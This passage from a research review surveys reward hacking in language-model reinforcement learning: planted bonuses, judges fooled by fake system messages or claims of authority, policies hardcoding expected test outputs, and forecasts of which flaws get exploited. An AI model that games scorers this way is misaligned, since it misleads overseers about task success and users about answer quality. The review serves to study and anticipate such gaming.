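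Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SimHack*, using 325 training runs on programming problems. The policy could earn full reward by solving the problem or by using a loophole. In one setup, the loophole was to write its own test function, and in the other, it was to tailor a program to the example tests in the prompt. Policies that used a loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to start using it in most of their answers. Repeating the same run with a different random seed also changed when this happened, which is a reason for caution about the single runs in CHERRL and the keyword experiments.

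When the tests were visible, the most common way to earn undeserved reward at first was to write a genuine attempt at a solution that was faulty but happened to pass. Writing the expected outputs directly into the program was much rarer at the start but eventually dominated. A plausible reason is that a program with the expected outputs written in passes those tests every time, while a faulty solution passes only by luck. If so, which method comes to dominate depends on how often each one succeeds when tried, as well as how often the policy tries it.

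### Competition from the task

How quickly the policy hacks the reward depends on what else it can gain, even when the word and the bonus stay the same. In its other experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that had to follow explicit rules, such as using no commas or having exactly five sentences. It then changed how hard the visible task was.

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers earn the bonus |
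| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass every rule to earn anything | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule applies | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking appeared fastest when the task was practically impossible, and fairly fast when it was trivially easy. Both results make sense if a bonus matters most where answers would otherwise tie. When the policy can still improve at the task, the two rewards compete. The table gives only one timing per setup, so a gap like 51 versus 58 steps could be chance. The twofold difference between the first and last rows is less likely to be.

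A safeguard that competes with the hidden bonus can backfire. When Prime Intellect added a visible rule that no word may contain the letter "v", which "silver" violates, the policy exploited the bonus more. The rule was hard to satisfy because so many ordinary words contain a "v", so the visible score soon stopped rising and the hidden bonus became the main way left to gain reward.

Warnings in the prompt were no more reliable. The small model's use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 64 without a warning, and at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colors. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the rise began at step 66 without the warning and step 53 with it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely despite the "not". Counting the word in the untrained model's answers under each prompt would test this. If the suggestion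 is right, the warning made the feature easier to change before training began.

The programming runs of Deng and colleagues give some support to the role of competition. When they ordered the problems from easy to hard, hacking became dominant earlier than under many other orderings. They suggest that correct programs become rarer as the problems get harder, so fewer of them compete with the loophole. Generating more answers per problem could also make hacking happen earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

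The cost hypothesis therefore has to compare the cost of changing a feature with the cost of other ways to raise the score. A policy may be much more likely to pad its answer to the coffee question if it can't supply the missing figures than if it can supply them for a similar gain in score.

### From planted flaws to real ones

These experiments show that policies can find undisclosed bonuses, and that equal bonuses can lead to anything from rapid hacking to none. They can't show which features real scorers overrate. A planted bonus is also unusually simple, because it has a fixed size and applies whenever the feature is present. A real judge may overrate a feature on some questions, ignore it on others, and reward it partly because it accompanies quality. Separate tests are needed to determine whether measurements on the starting policy can forecast the exploitation of flaws already present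 in judges.

A policy that exploits one planted word more readily than another policy doesn't exploit every other feature more readily. The two Llama versions also went through ordinary training against the reward model, without the "absolutely" bonus. Both lengthened their answers by nearly 170 words. The planning version, which had been quicker to exploit the planted word, added only 3.1 bullets per answer, while the other added 6.8. But the planning version more often praised its own answer or ended with a question to keep the user talking.

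OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental version of the keyword experiment. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the company traced this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with those words above other answers to the same problem. No one had intended this bonus, so no one was tracking the words during training, and OpenAI first investigated after users complained about the model's manner.

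The reward applied only when a prompt requested the Nerdy personality, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Reusing a model's answers in this way can make a later model use the words more often from the start, so the next training run needs less change to exploit a habit that an earlier run made common. CHERRL and the keyword experiments couldn't have detected this, because each run started from a model that had never received the bonus.

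## Forecasts made before training

In the experiments with planted flaws, the researchers chose what the scorer would overrate. A developer who trains against an ordinary LLM judge has to find the judge's flaws and then work out which ones the policy will learn to exploit. Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges, sampled the starting policies and recorded a score for every flaw before training. This let them test whether knowing a flaw's starting frequency improves on a forecast based on the judge alone.

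### Judges that accept worthless answers

The policy was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered math problems whose solutions are whole numbers. Each judge was a language model that compared the policy's answer with the known solution, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of worthless answer, including a lone punctuation mark, a bare assertion that the answer is correct, a claim of authority, a fake system message, and an opening phrase that introduces reasoning, with none following.

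The researchers measured a judge's false-positive rate for a pattern by submitting a typical example as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it. They measured the pattern's starting frequency by sampling 4,000 answers from the policy. They multiplied the two to get the pattern's exposure, expressed as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 2.56.

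The unmodified policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore raised the frequencies by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning set, and the doses rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern received each dose once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern doesn't depend on the dose, so this design separates the two factors in exposure, the pattern's frequency and its false-positive rate.

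The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and had no KL penalty. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no patterns added. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

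### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares forecasts based on different measurements. AUROC is the chance that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measured before training | Runs where the top-ranked pattern came first (of 12) | AUROC for whether a pattern is exploited (24 runs) |
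| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Starting frequency | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern to become common had the highest product of false-positive rate and starting frequency, though it was not the highest on either measure alone. This supports the part of the cost hypothesis that concerns rarity. Among flaws that a scorer rewards, the policy first exploits one that already appears often enough in its answers.

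The false-positive rate is nearly as good as exposure for predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. One reason is that only nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern in the 24 runs led to exploitation. Many of the others involve a judge that rarely accepts the pattern, and either measurement rules those out. The fine-tuning also made the false-positive rate a better predictor by ensuring that every pattern appeared at least occasionally. In the three control runs, the policy trained against the most vulnerable of the first four judges and exploited nothing, though an audit of that judge alone would have produced the same warnings as before.

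The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading forecast of whether the policy would exploit it. One verifier in the study scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, and the parent model it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the less accurate parent in one. The verifier accepted a lone punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the parent.

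Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A line fitted to the 12 first exploits predicts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in any of the main runs. For the unmodified policy, which has an exposure below 0.03, the line predicts onset beyond step 10,000, though this is far outside the tested range.

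Some of this evidence is weaker than a score of 12 out of 12 suggests. The 33 runs with added patterns began from only three starting policies, and the researchers did not repeat any of them under identical conditions to see whether the same pattern would win again. The data also don't show that multiplication is the right formula, because weighting the logarithm of starting frequency anywhere from about half to one and two-thirds times as heavily as that of the false-positive rate would have picked the same 12 winners. In the direct test of dose, exploitation occurred in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest, which is suggestive (p = 0.056).

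### When the judge's error rate points the wrong way

Ten more runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance. In six, they added only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. The table shows two of the six runs, which used the same judge.

| Run | Pattern | Starting frequency | False-positive rate | Exposure |
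| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Assertion of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Assertion of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In run A, the policy claimed authority more than three times as often as it asserted that its answer was correct. The judge accepted the assertion of correctness nine times out of ten, so an audit of the judge would have singled out that feature, but the claim of authority earned more than twice as many rewards at the start. The recorded forecast was that the claim of authority would take hold first, between steps 44 and 153, and it did so at step 60. In run B, the fake system message was more common than the assertion of correctness, but the judge accepted the assertion three times as often, and the assertion took hold first, also at step 60.

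The forecasts were right about which pattern would emerge in all six runs. Every onset fell inside its predicted window but came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The line used to predict timing came from runs with 14 competing patterns, and a pattern may grow faster when it has only one competitor. The researchers trained only from starting policies for which exposure clearly and stably favored one pattern. They dropped one planned pair because the prediction changed too often when they resampled the measurements. We therefore can't tell from these six runs how well exposure separates patterns that it favors almost equally.

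### Blocking a pattern

The other four recorded forecasts were for runs in which a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a flaw. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same pattern as before took hold first. In a third, they blocked the pattern that had previously taken hold first, and the pattern with the second-highest exposure replaced it, as predicted.

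The fourth forecast was wrong. With the previously exploited pattern blocked, the fake system message had the highest exposure, but the policy never exploited it. It exploited the claim of authority instead, which ranked third by exposure. Exposure counts rewards without subtracting what the policy would have earned anyway. The judge accepted the fake system message on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's outputs in general, so the message was only slightly more likely to earn a reward than an average answer. The claim of authority had a false-positive rate of 61%, which made its advantage over an average answer almost nine times as large.

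Lyu and colleagues also calculated a score that makes this subtraction. It raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, and it too ranked the winner first in all 12 main runs. But the fourth forecast would still have been wrong, because this score ranked the claim of authority second, behind the assertion of correctness.

The timing may matter more to a developer than the incorrect forecast. Blocking the previously exploited feature delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, so a judge with several comparable flaws needs more than one patch.

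### Why hard problems matter

The policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which it solved about 17% of the time before training. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time before training, it did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five pairs, it exploited no pattern on either set.

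GRPO's normalization explains much of this. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer gets a credit of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. A worthless answer therefore gets 2.47 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.35 if it is one of seven. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much credit on the hard problems.

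That ratio understates the difference, because the judge also rejects some of the worthless answers, which lose credit. A pattern's average credit is proportional to (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), where f is its false-positive rate. For the claim of authority, f is 61%, so the expression is about 0.98 when q is 21% and −0.06 when q is 64%. Training on the easy problems would therefore slightly discourage the pattern, even though the judge accepts it most of the time.

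The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides independent evidence that difficulty matters. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier dataset ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on a hard one, and hacking began later on the easier dataset. Extending the easy runs from 400 steps to 800 made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it.

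### Takeovers later in a run

Predicting which pattern a model will exploit first is not enough to predict which one the finished model will use, because another pattern can replace the first during training. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was 0.89 to 1.46, below the level at which anything took hold in the main runs.

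Every pattern that became common later in this way had a higher false-positive rate than the one before it. At the start, most of the policy's answers to hard problems fail, so any pattern that often passes spreads, and the one that earns rewards fastest becomes the most common. Once that pattern fills the groups, its pass rate is only average. If the claim of authority fills a group and passes 61% of the time, the assertion of correctness can still spread, because it passes 90% of the time. This requires the policy to still write the assertion occasionally. In run A above, the assertion disappeared from the policy's outputs before it could spread, and the claim of authority remained the most common pattern.

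Exposure therefore better predicts what happens first, and the false-positive rate matters more the longer training continues. Geodesic's simulation showed the same pattern.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues tried to forecast when reward hacking of any kind would dominate a training run. In their 325 programming runs, a policy's initial rate of hacking did not determine the outcome. They concluded that a forecast must account for the whole training setup, including the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

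The SimHack simulator keeps three probabilities for each programming problem: that the policy solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each step it draws a simulated batch of answers from these probabilities, calculates credits as GRPO would and adjusts the probabilities for every problem in the set. The sizes of these adjustments are fitted to real runs. A successful hack on one problem can also make hacking more likely on others. Once fitted, the simulator runs on an ordinary processor without a language model.

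The researchers fitted their forecasting model to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, then used it to forecast eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks. For each setup, they compared 100 simulated runs with real ones.

| Forecast based on | Typical error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
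| --- | --- | --- |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Onset varied so much between repeated runs that the median of five is a noisy predictor of the median of the next five. The simulator can average over any number of runs, so it could predict onset better than real runs did. One setup had an error of exactly zero in both rows, probably because hacking never reached half the answers and the researchers then recorded the last step as the onset. Without that setup, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

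The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves compute after about three setups. These figures exclude the compute used to measure the starting probabilities, for which the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total.

They also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with four orderings that looked good in simulation than with four simpler ones. One of the simpler orderings put the most hackable problems first, which may have exaggerated the difference.

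SimHack can't predict which feature a policy will exploit, because it puts every hack into one category. The mathematics allows separate categories for padding, lists and invented references, but nobody has published a test of this. The method also needs earlier runs in which the hacking occurred and a detector that recognizes it.

### Comparing flaws and comparing runs

Lyu and colleagues found starting frequency useful for comparing patterns within a run, while Deng and colleagues found it insufficient for comparing different runs. All the patterns in one run share the same policy, problems, learning rate and number of answers per step, so anything that speeds up or slows down training affects them all and can't change their order much. These factors can differ between runs, and then they can change the order. If onset time is inversely proportional to both starting frequency and learning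 rate, a policy that initially hacks in 1% of its answers will reach onset before one that hacks in 2%, provided its learning rate is three times as high.

When the training setup stays the same, a feature's starting frequency can also predict which runs will show exploitation sooner. Across the 14 cases of exploitation in their main runs, Lyu and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.84 between exposure and onset. These runs all used the same base model, learning rate and set of hard problems. Prime Intellect also held the model and prompt fixed when it found that more common words spread sooner.

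This removes only part of the disagreement. Policies can also differ in how quickly they learn to exploit something they have found, as the two versions of Llama did with "absolutely", and starting frequencies can't show that difference. A developer can reasonably use exposure to rank the flaws of one judge for one policy, but needs an earlier run to predict when the policy will exploit each flaw.

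### Forecasts for a large model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts that do rely on an earlier run. Beam is a chat and coding model with 501 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, its developers measured two things for each behavior. One is the share p of answers that show it. The other is its selective advantage g, meaning how many standard deviations higher such answers score than the alternatives to the same prompt. They then predicted the behavior's spread with the equation

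growth in log-odds per step ≈ 2k · g · p(1 − p)

where k is a constant that depends on the training method. They fitted k to one completed run and reused it for the others. Behaviors with a positive g should spread, those with a negative g should shrink, and those with a g near zero should stay where they are.

The factor p(1 − p) makes this equation the slower policy-gradient law from the mathematics above, although Reflection AI calls it a replicator-type equation. It therefore predicts very long waits for rare behaviors.

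For ordinary features, the equation combines how easily training can change a feature with how much the feature raises the score. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers contain unnecessary bullet points, which raise the score by 0.2 standard deviations, and 1% contain an invented reference, which raises it by a full standard deviation. Then g · p(1 − p) is 0.048 for the bullet points and 0.0099 for the references. The log-odds of bullet points grow almost five times as fast at first, even though an invented reference raises the score five times as much.

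The main published test concerns rewards rather than behaviors. A companion equation predicts how much each component of the reward will rise during training from how much the scores vary among answers to the same prompt. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based only on the best score among several sampled answers. Measurements at the start of training, together with one fitted constant, can therefore help predict reward gains, but the test doesn't show how accurately the method forecasts flaws.

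Reflection AI reports that the equation predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress unwanted behaviors. The company used such forecasts in a real training program to design filters and reward changes that suppressed template-heavy answers and unnecessary markdown formatting, which are the kind of features the cost hypothesis is about. But it doesn't report how many of its forecasts about behaviors were correct or incorrect, so we can't compare this method with exposure. The measurements also come from a few dozen groups of answers, so they would probably miss a behavior that appears once in a thousand answers.

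To teach Beam to admit ignorance, Reflection AI first used a judge with five grades, from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a refusal to answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection AI then switched to three grades: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, a tentative answer counts as declining, and answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the policy has a better than even chance of being right. Reflection AI reports discovering and fixing the exploit, but doesn't report having forecast it.

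The developers also raised the starting frequency of a behavior they wanted, which was declining to answer. The model rarely declined before this training, so they first fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, in about two-thirds of which the response was to decline. They then picked training questions on which the model's sampled answers differed in reward, so that it would have something to learn from. Lyu and colleagues also raised starting frequency, but to make worthless answers common enough to exploit.

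### Traits that accompany the reward

Exposure counts answers that a flawed judge wrongly accepts, so it can't detect a feature that spreads only because it accompanies good answers. Soubki and colleagues tested two examples of this hitchhiking in language models.

The first was the arithmetic experiment in which a small model learned to follow suggested options. In different runs, the suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and control runs had no suggestions. Sycophancy was measured by asking the trained model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong suggestion, and checking how much more often it chose a wrong answer when that answer was suggested. The effect ended near zero in the control runs and in runs where the training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, but it was almost total where they had been right at least half the time.

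A developer could have anticipated this split. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so following a suggestion beats guessing only if suggestions are right more often than that. A better forecast would use the untrained model's own accuracy instead of 25%.

The Price equation reproduced the total change in sycophancy to within 0.033 in every condition, on a scale where a model that always followed wrong suggestions would score about 1. As before, the equation was applied to changes that had already happened, so this was not a forecast.

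Soubki and colleagues came closer to a forecast in their second experiment, which tracked 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters while it trained on grade-school math. They chose five features that correlated most positively with reward before training, five that correlated most negatively, and five that hardly correlated at all. Over 20 steps, the first five generally rose, the second five generally fell, and the last five mostly stayed near their starting levels. The initial correlations therefore indicated the direction of change but not its size. They were also useful only briefly, because the features leveled off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving.

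Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Separating those pressures would help a developer decide whether to change the scorer or the training data, since correcting the scorer's errors won't stop a trait that becomes more common only because it accompanies correct answers.

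### Measuring exploits that almost never occur

All these forecasts need a starting frequency, but counting exploits is impractical when they occur once in a million answers. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such frequencies indirectly. The researchers started a model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, let the model continue, and then corrected for how unlikely it was to write those words itself. If 4% of the continuations contain an exploit, and the model would write that opening once in a million answers, then exploits that follow this opening occur in four of every 100 million answers.

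To find natural-sounding openings, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to write exploits without reasoning, then asked it to reason and used the beginnings of that reasoning. They tested the method on programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers.

The estimates were far too low when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, the method gave about three exploits per billion answers, but the researchers observed about three per 10,000. The borrowed openings were about exploiting the checker, whereas most early exploits followed innocent reasoning that happened to end in bad code. A low estimate from this method is therefore not evidence that a run is safe. Similarly, a developer who prompts a model to deceive in order to estimate how often it invents references could miss all those it invents while trying to be helpful.

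The trend in the estimates was more informative. Over the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the exploit types that would later exceed 10% of answers from those that wouldn't. Over the first two, it did so with an AUROC of 0.90. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that stayed at or below 10% came from models that the researchers had never trained on exploits. The researchers also used fine-tuning on examples of exploits in place of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI regards the task as much easier than forecasting a real run. The method also needs a few early checkpoints, so it would warn a developer soon after training begins, not beforehand.

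### Length, tone, hedging and citations

The best-tested forecasts concern answers that no reader would accept, such as a lone punctuation mark. The mark replaces the whole answer, whereas padding, lists and references are added to one, so the difficulty of the problem could matter differently for the two kinds of feature. On an easy math problem, a policy gains little by replacing a correct answer with a worthless one, because the correct answer already earns full reward. But if a judge gives extra credit for length, the policy can solve the problem and pad the solution too. Prime Intellect found that its planted word, which earned a bonus on top of the task score, spread fairly quickly when the task was trivially easy. Easy prompts therefore may not protect against padding, lists or references.

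A false-positive rate doesn't suit these features either, since a chatbot's judge seldom just accepts or rejects an answer. Reflection AI's g is easier to adapt. For lists, references and stock disclaimers, g is the rescaled score difference between the answers in a counterfactual pair. For length, the equivalent is the change in score when an answer is one standard deviation longer than usual for its prompt, rescaled in the same way. If one standard deviation is 100 tokens, the extra tokens add 0.05 points, and scores normally vary by 0.2 points, then g is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The spread of lengths then replaces rarity as the measure of how hard the feature is to change.

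Formatting is the only feature in the coffee example for which developers have described forecasts in a real training program, and Reflection AI hasn't published a success rate for those forecasts. None of these studies recorded a forecast for length, confident tone, hedging or citations. Citations would be the most revealing test of the cost hypothesis, because a forecast based on their rarity would differ from one based on how easy they are to invent. The test would require a judge that measurably favors invented references, though, and newer judges may have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Lyu and colleagues audited one 2026 model that accepted each of their 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. They didn't train against it because they expected it to reward too few exploits to produce a result.

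## Released models and public preference votes

Testing the citation forecast requires scorers who credit references without checking them, and people who vote on chatbot answers may do this. Public votes show which features people favor in the answers of released models, and two episodes from April 2025 show what can happen when developers pursue people's approval.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

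Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength such that

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

Under this equation, a chatbot could get a high strength from long, heavily formatted answers whose content is no better. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four terms for the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. It divided each difference by the sum of the two counts, so 40 tokens against 20 is a much bigger gap (0.33) than 520 against 500 (0.02). It then normalized the results to make the coefficients comparable.

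In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added terms for emoji and tone. A language model had labeled the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Formatting terms only, 2024 | Length and formatting, 2024 | Tone and emoji added, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
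| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |

If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, a length coefficient of 0.249 implies that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the chatbots are equally strong. An answer with one standard deviation more lists than its rival wins 51% of the time under the same condition.

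Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by almost three-quarters, while adding formatting lowers the coefficient for length only from 0.267 to 0.249. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore seems to come from the length of the answers that contain them. Formatting helped little in these votes without extra length, although *From Lists to Emojis* argues that models can exploit format biases to rank higher on this site.

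Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs gave nearly the opposite result. People usually chose the version with a list, but chose the longer version only a third of the time. The two length results are compatible if longer answers usually contain more information in ordinary use, but the artificially lengthened ones mostly contained padding. Refusals could also contribute, since they are short and probably lose. For lists, the regression used the number in each answer, whereas the controlled pairs compared an answer with a list to one without.

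The regression controls for which two chatbots are compared, but not for the quality of the particular answers they gave, so a style coefficient is not a reward weight. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

Five chatbots originally shared sixth place because the site gives equal ranks to models it can't separate statistically. Controlling for all four features spread them from 4th to 18th.

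| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The controlled ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more correct information, controlling for length removes some credit the model deserves. But the uncontrolled votes are also flawed. *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

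### Tone, and later versions of the method

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates also reflect which chatbots wrote cheerfully and how long their answers were. The regression controls for both and gives tone much smaller coefficients than length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

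Neither regression includes a term for hedging. An analysis by the blogger ascl1u included hedging and sycophancy scores among 11 text features, and predicted the winners of later votes on the site with an AUROC of 0.656. Surface features therefore predict winners somewhat better than chance, but this figure doesn't show how much hedging contributes, and some of the features are related to quality.

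LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses additional features for style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, whose entries run from July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't mention adding tone or emoji to these features. In August 2025, the site returned its ranking of search chatbots to the plain equation because style affected votes on those chatbots differently. In May 2026, the site added two terms for a new kind of vote, collected during ordinary conversations. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of a model whose developer also made the model used earlier in the conversation.

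Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Voters may prefer a faster answer, but a chatbot can't become faster by choosing different words, so training can't exploit that preference through the text.

### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from users in 136 countries. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry equation, as LMSYS had done.

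The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so between two equally strong chatbots, the one whose answer had one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time. The association was strongest when people asked for analysis. It was not significant when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because someone who can try out a suggested fix needs a reference less.

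To test whether citations had to support an answer's claims to win votes, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight categories and downloaded the cited pages. A language model split each answer into claims, matched each claim to its citation, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. People checked some of these judgments. The researchers then added the numbers of supporting, contradicting and irrelevant citations to the regression.

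| Kind of citation | Coefficient | Implied win rate, one standard deviation more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning the vote almost as strongly as supporting ones. Voters behaved like the scorer described earlier, which checks whether a source exists but not whether it supports the sentence.

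Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and an obvious alternative explanation for the link between citations and votes is length, which had a coefficient of 0.334 in the same votes. An answer that makes more claims will usually contain more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, so both counts could partly measure how much the answer covers. The researchers also fitted a regression with length, citation count and source type together, but they used it to adjust the chatbots' scores and don't report its citation coefficient.

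The labels are imperfect too. The researchers told the language model to label pages "irrelevant" if they had no bearing on the claim, but among the pages with that label they found some that were related to the topic and some that differed only subtly from the claim. A voter who clicked one of these links might reasonably have found it useful. The result for contradicting citations is hard to interpret, since voters may have penalized them or there may have been too few to tell.

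A second comparison gives some idea of how search affects votes when citations are hidden. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena with and without search. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without won 156, with 245 ties. In Search Arena, where citations were visible, chatbots with search beat the version without it by 126 votes to 90. Visible citations may have helped, but the questions and opponents were also different there.

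These votes resemble the citation case more closely than do the audits of judges, in which fake references seldom misled the best reward models. But the citations that voters saw pointed to real pages that a search tool had returned, so the study doesn't show how voters would treat an invented paper.

The search tool also makes it easier for a policy to add citations. Answers in Search Arena averaged between 4.2 and 6.9 citations, depending on the type of question. A policy that already cites several pages per answer can easily be trained to cite more, so the earlier expectation that citations would rise later than length applies only to policies that rarely cite anything. Training on these votes might increase citations early, if the association reflects what voters reward. However, models that reason before answering generally did better than similar models that don't, even though they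 cited fewer pages.

### The chat-tuned Llama 4

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, in *The Llama 4 herd*. A version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, soon ranked second on LMArena, but it was not the version Meta had released to the public. On April 8, LMArena described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Meta had partly disclosed the customization. Its head of generative AI, whom Willison also quotes, attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". AINews reported that Meta said it had optimized this version for "conversationality".

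LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In these, the experimental version of Llama 4 gave longer, more engaging answers than the public version and used many emoji, which the public version did not, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. When LMArena tested the public version, several older models outperformed it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

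Length and formatting can therefore explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Tone may explain more, since the experimental version also fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for it. Emoji were that version's most conspicuous feature, but their coefficient was slightly negative, so voters may have liked other features that appeared alongside them.

Meta explained its goal but not its method. It may have trained the model against a reward model that favored chatty answers, fine-tuned it on chatty examples, or picked the most popular of several versions. Only training against the reward model would be a case of a policy exploiting a scorer.

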